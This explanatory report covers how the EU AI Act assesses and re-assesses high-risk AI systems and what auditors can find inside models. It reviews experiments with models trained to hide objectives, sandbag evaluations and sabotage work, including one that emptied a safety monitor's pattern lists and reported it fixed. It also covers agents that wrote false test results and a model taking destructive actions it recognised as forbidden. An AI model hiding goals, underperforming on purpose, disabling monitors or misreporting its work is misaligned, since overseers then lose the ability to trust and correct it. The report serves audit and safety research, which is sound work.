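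A provider can take its system out of the high-risk category by concluding that the system performs only a preparatory task or otherwise poses no significant risk. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system, and an authority can later overrule the conclusion.

### Postponed rules and missing standards

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for products under Annex I. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending regulation of July 2026 moved the dates to December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I. Systems already on the market that are intended for public authorities have until August 2030.

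Missing standards were one reason for the delay. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

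That first standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how a company works, so it contains no benchmark for judging whether a filter is good enough. A draft standard on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, would set out the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence for each requirement.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels mainly gained time. She objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it requires too little outside examination could make the same criticism of the delay, since the amendment leaves most of Annex III to self-assessment.

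### The contents of the technical documentation

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists everything the documentation must contain. The table covers the parts that matter most for an architecture audit.

| Subject | What Annex IV requires | In the recruitment version |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How software components "build on or feed into each other", and how the system interacts with outside software and other AI systems | The path from an applicant's file through the model and the filter to the recruiter, and every tool the agent can call |
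| Data | Where training data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it, and its main characteristics | Which past applications trained the ranking, and who had judged them |
| Testing | Procedures, data and measures of accuracy and robustness, with logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed | Ranking errors by group, and the filter's misses on each outgoing channel |
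| Oversight | An assessment of the measures people need to oversee the system and interpret its outputs | Whether a recruiter can see why an applicant ranked low, and can override the ranking |
| Changes | Any changes determined in advance, how the system will stay compliant through them, and a description of relevant changes over its life | The monthly model update and the growing memory |

The architecture entry in Annex IV is more direct than is usual in earlier audit frameworks. An engineer who honestly described how the components connect would have to include the calendar tool and show that its text bypasses the filter. But Annex IV does not require anyone to generate the description from the code, so the description could still omit this gap.

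The developer of the recruitment version also rents its language model, so it depends on the supplier to describe the model's training data. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. Small and medium-sized firms, and some slightly larger ones, may use a simplified documentation form, which notified bodies must accept.

### When an assessor may see the data and the model

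If a notified body is involved, it follows the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, assessing the provider's quality management system and examining the technical documentation of the particular AI system. It gets access to anything beyond the documents in steps.

The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant and necessary for its work, including remotely if appropriate. It may ask the provider for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself. It may access the model and its parameters only if this is necessary to assess conformity, all other reasonable means have failed, and it makes a reasoned request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

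An assessor therefore starts with what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access and may never get white-box access. This order makes sense for an ordinary fault in the office agent, because the calendar gap is visible in the software around the model. Annex VII does not list source code separately, so the assessor would probably have to request it as further evidence.

The order works less well for faults hidden in the model. An assessor can see the parameters only after showing that other methods are insufficient, but if the model behaves well in every test, the assessor has no evidence that the tests were insufficient.

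If a system passes the assessment, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions. The provider must then tell the body about planned changes that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. The body decides whether each change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. It also audits the provider's quality management system periodically and may run additional tests on certified systems during those audits.

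### When a change counts as a new system

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

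CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, tests the definition on a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the personnel department feeds it attendance records, adds video analysis and uses it to decide promotions, the change is probably substantial. The retailer then becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Three smaller changes are harder to classify:

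- retraining on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift accuracy between groups
- lowering the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page, with no change to code or training data
- a vendor's update that replaces the underlying language model and noticeably changes the accuracy of the rankings

Whether a change requires a new assessment depends heavily on what the initial assessment anticipated. A provider can make a wide range of changes without a new assessment, but only if it described them in advance. CERRE calls the decision about how much to describe a strategic choice for the provider.

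Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the documentation. For the recruitment version, this would cover the agent's memory, which changes as people use it. The monthly model update comes from the developer and isn't learning in this sense, but the general definition of substantial modification already exempts changes that the provider planned. The documentation must describe both, and "the system will improve over time" would hardly be enough, since Annex IV requires a detailed description and the means of keeping the system compliant.

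These plans are only loosely "pre-approved". A notified body would examine the plan for a biometric system, but the developer of a recruitment system writes the plan, assesses it and later decides whether an update stayed within it.

If the developer sells the first copy of the recruitment version in November 2027, before the high-risk rules take effect, the rules will not apply to any copy until the design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a monthly update would bring the system under the rules, because it may never have had an initial assessment in which the developer could plan its changes.

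Small changes can also add up. Suppose each monthly update lets the filter miss 0.2 percentage points more of the messages it should block. No single update looks important, but after a year the filter misses 2.4 points more. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it warns about the extra burden. It also wants routine updates to generally stay outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the series of papers, and all three would benefit from that exemption. The argument for it, that developers may avoid improving a system if every improvement triggers an assessment, is still reasonable.

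A change to one system can also degrade another. In CERRE's hospital example, one system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it on data from more recent patients, as its change plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The second system's maker tested it on scores that had a different meaning, so it may now miss a deteriorating patient, even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

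### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

Under existing US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) procedure, a manufacturer must seek a new review if a change to medical software could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement works poorly for software whose main advantage is its ability to improve with data.

In April 2019, the agency published a discussion paper on the problem. The AI devices it had cleared until then were typically "locked", meaning the same input always gave the same result. The paper proposed letting a manufacturer submit two documents with its original application, one on the changes it expected to make and one on how it would make them safely. In one example, software monitors intensive-care patients for signs of instability. The manufacturer could retrain it to give fewer false alarms under the plan, but would need another review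 to claim that it could predict instability 15 minutes ahead, because doctors would then use it differently.

The FDA authorised heart ultrasound software with a predetermined change control plan in February 2020, and Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022. The agency issued final guidance on the plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan now has three parts.

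- The description of modifications lists each planned change and what the device will do differently afterwards.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result against acceptance criteria and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

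The guidance recommends that the plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, all within the device's intended use. If an update fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

The main difference from the EU Act is that the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, whereas most providers under Annex III will judge their own. Annex IV also does not explicitly require numerical acceptance limits or a separate assessment of how several planned changes might interact, though a provider could borrow both from the FDA format. Even an FDA plan would not automatically solve the hospital problem, because the manufacturer of the first device may not know which other devices use its scores.

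### A change plan for the office agent

Here is a short plan in the American style for the ordinary office agent's monthly update. No law requires such a plan for this product, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | A newer version of the language model from the same supplier, and edits to its standing instructions |
| Parts that stay fixed | The filter, the permission check, the list of tools and the rules for memory |
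| Test set | New tasks each month that lead the model to write salary figures, passwords or customer records to people who should not get them. Testing continues until 473 such messages have reached the filter on each of five channels: email, chat, calendar invitations, shared files and expense notes |
| Limit on leaks | At most one missed message per channel |
| Limit on forbidden actions | None, after trying every tool action with every type of employee account |
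| Limit on lost usefulness | On 1,000 ordinary tasks, a success rate no more than two percentage points below that of the version originally assessed |
| Rollback rule | Return to the previous model within one hour after any confirmed leak through the new one, and set aside the memory notes written since the update |
| Outside the plan | A tool that lets the agent make telephone calls |

The test has to run the whole system, because if the developer sent the same stored messages to an unchanged filter every month, the result would never change. Only messages from the new model can show whether the filter handles that model's wording. Messages that the model refuses to write don't count towards the 473, because they never test the filter.

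The leak limit uses the calculation from machine safety. A filter that misses 1% of messages on a channel would have a 5% chance of passing the test, which allows at most one miss in 473 messages. A test this strict will also stop some good updates. A filter that misses only 0.1% passes a channel about 92% of the time and all five about 65% of the time, so the developer would have to cancel or repair roughly one update in three. To pass all five in about 98% of months, the filter would have to miss no more than 0.02%.

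This gives the developer a strong incentive to repeat a failed test until the system passes by luck. The plan should therefore allow one attempt per version and require the developer to log it before seeing the result.

Under the limit on usefulness, no update may score more than two points below the version originally assessed. If each update were compared with the previous month's version instead, the score could fall by two points every month, or 24 points in a year. An auditor would look for a fixed baseline like this in any change plan.

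The telephone tool falls outside the plan because it opens a sixth channel that the text filter cannot check. The developer would have to design a safeguard for speech and assess the system again. The permission check would also need new rules about whom the agent may call.

### Abilities that nobody listed

Suppose the supplier's next model can produce images. The plan permits a newer model from the same supplier, and the update passes every test because the tests count only text messages. The office agent then turns the salary table into a picture, which the filter cannot read, and attaches it to an email, even though everyone followed the plan.

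The basic objection to change plans for general-purpose models is that the developer of a language model often learns what a new version can do only after training it, and users discover more later. The FDA's approach works best when a manufacturer can name each change and test for its effects. CERRE also notes that a general-purpose system usually has no initial conformity assessment for a defined purpose, so there is no assessed baseline to measure a change against.

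A system's purpose can also change gradually without an update. Staff in a personnel department may first ask a general assistant to summarise applications and later to compare the applicants. CERRE considers it unclear when this becomes a high-risk use. An agent might also take on such a task as part of a larger one, without anyone having decided to use it for recruitment. A plan that covers only the supplier's updates would miss both cases.

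Defenders of change plans can reply that a plan can specify what the model is connected to instead of listing its abilities. In the image example, it would have helped if the plan had also said that the system passes on only plain text and that the software around the model discards everything else. A plan can also include conditions that suspend it. For instance, if a new model is much better than its predecessor at finding security flaws, the plan could lapse until someone has re-examined the permission check. The main alternative, a full assessment every month, might often finish after the next update had arrived.

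The disagreement depends on whether harm has to pass through something the developer controls. For the office agent it mostly does, so a plan that keeps channels and permissions fixed is valuable even if the model's new abilities are unknown. Such a plan gives little protection when the text itself is harmful, as when a model explains to a user how to make a poison. A tripwire only works for abilities that someone thought to test. The EU puts the most capable general-purpose models under separate rules with their own code of practice.

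A reasonable change plan for a general-purpose model would therefore be more limited than one for a medical device. It could cover updates that leave the connections unchanged and keep the model's abilities below stated levels. It would also need an expiry date, perhaps after six months, so that someone regularly reconsiders which abilities to test.

### Comparing the documents with the running system

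An assessor who reads only the documents can still find many problems, especially by comparing the documents with one another. If the architecture diagram shows a calendar tool but the test logs cover only email and chat, nobody has tested the filter on calendar invitations. The assessor may also notice that a test report is for last month's model, that the responsible engineer signed it after the release, or that the change plan has no rollback rule. The assessor can also find errors in reasoning, such as a leak rate calculated by multiplying two failure rates without showing that the safeguards fail independently.

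An auditor who only reads the documents cannot discover a connection that all of them omit, or tell whether the filter is switched on at a customer's site or whether the logged tests took place. The coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment wrote false test results. A developer that lets an AI agent prepare its test logs could unknowingly file similar ones.

A few inexpensive checks would cover much of this. The assessor can extract the list of tools from the running agent and compare it with the documentation, or compare a digital fingerprint of the installed software with the tested version's. The assessor could also send an invented salary figure to an outside address through every channel, which would expose the calendar gap in minutes if the list of channels came from the running system.

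European law allows such checks but doesn't always require them. Under Annex VII, a notified body must run its own tests only if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, so convincing documents can make them unnecessary. For the recruitment version, no outsider has to run tests before sale. Authorities can investigate later, and the 2026 amendment lets the Commission's AI Office order access to the systems it supervises, inspect premises and appoint outside auditors. The office mainly supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying model, so a national authority would usually supervise a developer that rents its model.

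An assessor could also repeat a random sample of the logged tests. The plan for the office agent produces 2,365 filter results a month. If 5% of the logged passes would fail on a second run, an assessor who repeats 59 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in a thousand would fail, the assessor will probably find none in a sample of 59, and would have to repeat nearly the whole log to have the same chance.

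## Experiments on what auditors can find inside a model, 2024 to 2026

The EU AI Act lets an outside assessor examine a model's parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed. How much this restriction limits an audit depends on how much the auditor could learn from the parameters. Since 2024, researchers have tried to measure this by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them.

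The faults in these experiments differ from the office agent's calendar gap, which an auditor can find by tracing the connections. Suppose the supplier's latest model has learned in training to protect salary figures unless a request mentions a tax inspection. The architecture diagram and test logs would both be accurate, but nobody would notice the fault unless a tester happened to mention a tax inspection.

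### What each kind of access adds

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued for giving auditors more than black-box access. Querying a model can prove that a fault exists, but no finite number of queries can rule one out, and auditors tend to ask only the questions that occur to them. The trial counts from machine safety don't solve this, since they apply only to inputs like the ones tested. With access to the model's internals and history, auditors can use additional methods.

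| Access | What the auditor can do with it | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model apart from the rest of the system and alter its inner workings | Disturb the model's internal signals slightly and see whether it starts revealing salaries |
| Activations | Look for signs of what the model has recognised or knows | Check whether the model registers that a recipient is an outsider |
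| Gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output | Search efficiently for inputs that make the model fail | Look for strange strings of text that make it ignore its instructions |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on a few examples | Bring out abilities that earlier training suppressed | See how few examples undo its refusal to share passwords |
| Training data and records | Trace faults to their source, and choose tests that complement the developer's own | Search the data for leaked personnel files, and read the results of failed internal tests |

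The evidence that gradients help auditors is strongest in image recognition, where attacks that use them find weaknesses much more effectively than searches without them. Language models are harder to attack this way because text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, and skilled people or black-box searches can compete with gradient-based attacks. Casper and colleagues also note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on openly available models. They take this as a sign of how powerful white-box methods are. An auditor without white-box access can therefore get some of the same benefit if a similar open model exists.

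Their example for activations is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' politics could train a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal signals, whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. A successful classifier doesn't show that the model is adjusting them, because a capable model given the statement "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly encode that information whether or not it uses it.

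In 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways than direct source code access to verify a system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a more careful case for this black-box approach, arguing that the same tests work whatever the model's design and carry fewer of the risks that come with stronger access.

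Casper and colleagues list what each kind of access makes possible, but the list doesn't show that auditors who have that access find more faults. To test that, someone has to know in advance which faults the model has.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to have a secret goal connected with reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. They then trained it to conceal the goal under hostile questioning. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026) that four human teams investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it.

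Marks and colleagues also introduced a questioning method that later auditors have used, in which the auditor has such a model write the user's next message instead of an answer. The model was trained to conceal information when writing as the assistant, so it may reveal that information when writing as the user.

Three successes in four attempts is encouraging but weak evidence, since a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99% could plausibly produce it. The game also included no harmless models designed to look suspicious, so it could not measure how often a team would wrongly flag a harmless one. The teams could not play again because they now knew the answer.

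### Automated auditors

An AI agent can repeat an audit many times from the same starting point. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes three agents. The first investigates a model using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. In the game that the four teams had played, it found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its early guesses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and used another process to combine their findings. This raised the rate to 42%.

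If ten such attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.87^10, or about 75%. A combined process will usually do worse, because someone would still have to recognise the right answer among ten confident reports.

The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many conversations it flagged.

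Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the hidden-goal game. The usefulness of the search supports Casper and colleagues' argument for giving auditors access to training records. But Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent, so the success rates there may overstate how well the agent would do on other models.

### AuditBench

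Researchers cannot learn which auditing tools work in general by testing them on a single hidden goal, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, an open model. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations. Each behaviour appears in four versions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and half from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalised examples of confession.

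The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool before making ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. This is more lenient than a real audit, where false accusations would matter. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
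| Having the target continue raw text, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the opening words of the target's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
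| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. White-box tools helped on only some of the models. The next table lists the average effect of five white-box tools compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
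| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 either way |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest models, which were trained on documents with weaker training, and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on conversations with stronger training. Testing a tool only on the easiest models would have greatly overstated its usefulness.

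Extra information can distract an auditor and make it perform worse. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. In other runs, the tool produced good evidence but the agent failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into recognisable features, pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code.

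White-box tools helped in a few cases. Some of the models criticised AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. On one version of the model, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder. But it did so in 15 with each of two black-box tools that used a helper model.

Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between having a tool and using it well to narrow as agents improve. For now, a legal right to inspect activations would probably be of little use to an auditor who has two weeks and no experience reading them.

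### Missed faults and false alarms

A model may behave differently when tested, which could undermine any audit that relies on tests. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied this with the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during evaluations, and tried to make the difference hard to detect. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the two, using conversation records, prompts and detectors that read the models' activations.

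The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It wrongly flagged all three normal models and missed one of the other two. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, the team classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model normal.

Training was still the most useful method. One test question with its correct answer was enough to restore the full performance of both models that had been holding back. An auditor who wants to know what a model can do should therefore ask for permission to fine-tune it. But training sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had hidden anything. Taylor and colleagues caution that the behaviour they planted may be easier to remove by training than one that arose naturally, and that a single team's results cannot give reliable detection rates.

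Anthropic's staff had more success with an easier task. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless versions. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, emptied its lists of suspicious patterns and reported the monitor fixed. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who reviews the results of Anthropic's real pre-release audits, did the same here and within two hours correctly judged whether each of the five models was a saboteur, which coin flips would achieve once in 32 attempts.

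The automated agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two but left this out of its overall report, and their average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless versions. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most alarming scores. An outside auditor should therefore ask for the individual records as well as the summary. The saboteurs had no training in avoiding detection, so the result is weak evidence about models that hide their behaviour.

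Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, measured false alarms in a simpler setting. They used small models that use 25 medical facts to predict how stroke patients will fare. They planted one flaw, such as a reversed risk factor, in each of 24 copies and mixed these with eight unaltered models. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, and could only send in patient data and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models, typically in about 16 minutes.

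It also reported many other problems, including an average of about 11 per audit that the researchers could check. Of these 1,089 reports, 60% failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but too small to count, while 15% of all 1,089 reports described something that wasn't in the model. A hospital that acted on every report would waste a lot of effort, but checking each one against the model takes little.

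Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two unaltered neural networks. With the weights, the auditor's description of a network accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the predictions, compared with 94.7% without them. This is good evidence that white-box access adds little when a system has only a few inputs and the auditor can query it freely. The office agent's permission check is such a system, but the agent's language model accepts almost any text, so the conclusion doesn't extend to it.

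### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

Researchers call a model with a planted flaw a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. The main uncertainty in this research is probably how well these models represent real ones.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent looked for odd answers in ordinary conversations, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the input names in a short program that picks random numbers evidently misled the model Gemma-3-27B. It stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers when the inputs were called "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

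The researchers then asked a second agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some copies of this agent saw only the conversation. Others could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, all of which had helped auditors find planted flaws. None of the tools improved the predictions for either model tested. Changing the AI model behind the predicting agent made no difference, and neither did an overnight automated search for better settings.

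Karvonen and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. A planted flaw often shows up in the activations as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural error is usually already in the conversation, like the names "max" and "min". The tools' outputs included both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool describes activations in plain language, and its descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

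The experiment covers only behaviour whose cause an auditor can find by editing the prompt, without access to the model's internals. A complete investigation of this kind costs roughly $1 to $2. Interpretability would be most valuable where prompt editing can't reveal the cause. Researchers can't check a tool's answers there, however, and its failures in cases they can check are a reason to trust those answers less.

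How a researcher plants a flaw also affects how easily auditors find it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 published test models and found that the training had damaged them. Their chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning scored 47% for similarity to the original's. Some answered "yes" or "no" but could no longer explain a decision, which deprived auditors of an obvious source of evidence.

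Wang and colleagues then trained their own medical models to be biased about patients' race, sex or age, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. Among the models with a racial bias, those that had kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about the bias, but among the models with a sex bias, those that had kept better chat skills revealed less. Researchers therefore can't correct for unrealistic models by assuming that real ones are always easier, or always harder, to audit.

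Success rates on planted flaws could overstate or understate how well auditors would find natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on one narrow behaviour alters a small, readable part of a model, which may make a planted flaw easier to find than one that developed gradually. But they also trained their models not to admit to their flaws, whereas a model with an ordinary flaw may reveal it when asked the right question. A planted-flaw experiment is therefore good evidence that a method can work, but its success rate is poor evidence of how many natural flaws the method would catch.

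A newer method has shown some promise on natural faults. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model relearns an existing habit more easily than it learns a new one. They train the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small fraction p of the trainable parameters change. They then calculate

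R = behaviour score after training the fraction p / behaviour score after training all of them

A high R for a small p suggests that the model already had the behaviour. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Ordinary test prompts did not reveal this, and other researchers had found it only through a large automated search. At p = 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

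An auditor using this method has to name the behaviour but does not need to know what triggers it. For the office agent's model, examples of leaked salaries that do not mention a tax inspection might be enough. The choice of p matters, because training too few parameters teaches the model nothing and training too many teaches any model the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have tried the method on only two natural behaviours and have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

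### Interpretability in assessments before release

AI companies publish system cards that report their tests of new models. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a broad assessment of the model's behaviour and tests of its cybersecurity skills. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also uses interpretability as evidence. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that analysis of the model's internals indicates it is aware, as it acts, that these actions are transgressive.

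If this is correct, it affects the remedy. A model that deletes a folder because it misinterprets the request needs clearer information, while one that deletes it despite identifying the deletion as forbidden needs different training or a stronger permission check. Behavioural records might look the same in both cases.

Nobody has an independent way to confirm what the model recognised. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, observe that the company's cards use interpretability mainly for questions like this, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so, and that the conclusions are usually hedged.

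One defence of these tools is that they only need to suggest ideas for people to test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an interpretability tool had supplied the idea, and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four from a description of the behaviour alone. In one case, a model answered an English question in Russian because its training data had paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

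An auditor could reasonably treat an interpretability result as a lead until a behavioural experiment supports it. If no experiment is possible, the auditor could ask the developer to run the same tool on models with planted faults and on models without them, and to report how often it was right about each. Planted faults would be imperfect substitutes for real ones, but the auditor would at least have an error rate for the tool.

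### Confirming the model's identity

An audit of the office agent's model does not help a hospital that receives a different model. The developer rents the model through an online service, and the model's answers do not show which weights produced them.

A cryptographic hash is the simplest way to identify a model. It turns a file of any size into a short code, which is 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 standard. Changing a single weight almost certainly gives a different code, and finding another file with the same code is considered infeasible. The auditor computes the hash of the weights during the audit and prints it in the report. The supplier's servers compute it again whenever they load the model. The hash can be public because nobody can work out the weights from it.

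A hash covers only the files used to compute it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations with different levels of safeguards. If both use the same weights, they will have the same weight hash, so an architecture audit should also include hashes of the filters, standing instructions and permission settings. A supplier may also compress a model to run it more cheaply, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. The simplest approach is to audit the compressed version that customers will use.

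The supplier could still report the right hash while running something else. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, makes this harder. It is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory, so even the owner of the computer should not be able to see or alter what happens inside. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. Anyone can check this signed statement, called an attestation, against the chip maker's public records.

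*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to test runs in three steps.

1. The model's owner and the auditor load the model, the audit code and the test questions into an enclave.
2. The enclave runs the tests.
3. The system publishes the results, with an attestation, in a public register, where users can later check that they are dealing with the audited model.

The developer keeps its weights secret from the auditor, and the auditor keeps the questions secret from the developer, who might otherwise train the model on them. The prototype ran typical benchmarks on Llama-3.1, whose weights are public, so the pilot showed that the procedure works but put no valuable secret at risk. An attestation confirms only that a particular test ran on a particular model, so it would be just as valid for a test of 500 trick requests that never mention a calendar invitation. Everyone also has to trust the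 chip maker, since a flaw in the chip's protection could expose the secrets or allow false attestations.

Zero-knowledge proofs can replace trust in the hardware with mathematics. The supplier first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. With each answer, it supplies a proof that weights matching the commitment produced that answer from the customer's question. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, which is a serious obstacle for a large language model. A small conventional program, such as the permission check, would take much less computation to prove.

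An auditor could reduce the work by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers, just as an assessor can repeat a sample of logged tests. The supplier must send each answer before it learns whether the auditor will ask for a proof. Otherwise, it could use the audited model only for the answers being checked.

### Protecting secrets during an investigation

Enclaves and proofs suit fixed tests better than open-ended investigations, in which the auditor decides what to try next after seeing each result. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to protect a developer's secrets during such investigations. The developer can let auditors run white-box analyses remotely while the weights stay on its own servers. Some results would still reveal too much. For instance, the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the weights, so the two sides need a procedure for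 settling disputes about particular requests. Another option is to give the auditor a mock model to develop tests on, and then run the finished tests on the real one.

Auditors can also work in a secure room at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites. Contracts can also require auditors to keep information confidential, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

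Fine-tuning is relatively easy to offer safely, since companies such as OpenAI already let customers train models through an online service without seeing the weights. Kane and colleagues suggest adapting such services for their method, which would require an option to limit how many parameters change. The office agent's developer could then test its rented model for hidden behaviors without a copy of the weights.

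## The first audits of frontier developers and the assurance levels, 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They decide what outsiders can see of an unreleased model, and nobody knows in advance what is wrong with it. Both have limited every early assessment of these developers. In the planted-flaw experiments, by contrast, the researchers decided what the auditors could see and knew what they should find.

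### Tests before release

OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4 in 2023. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), the company said the testers of its o3 model included the American and British governments' AI institutes and three private organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. They received early versions of the model as well as the final release candidates.

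Such tests mostly ask whether a model could help someone attack computers or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and increasingly whether it tends to deceive. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field up to December 2025 and found that most testers had only black-box access. The government institutes sometimes got more, including internal documents and the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Their tests revealed safety problems that developers fixed before release, which is probably the best evidence that the work is useful.

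Testers often had only days, and rarely more than a few weeks. Some developers updated the model during a test, or substituted a weaker version when their servers were overloaded, without telling the testers. Governments have published little about their results, although the British institute publishes more than most. The tests concentrate on the model, so a test of the office agent's rented model would leave out the filter and the permission check.

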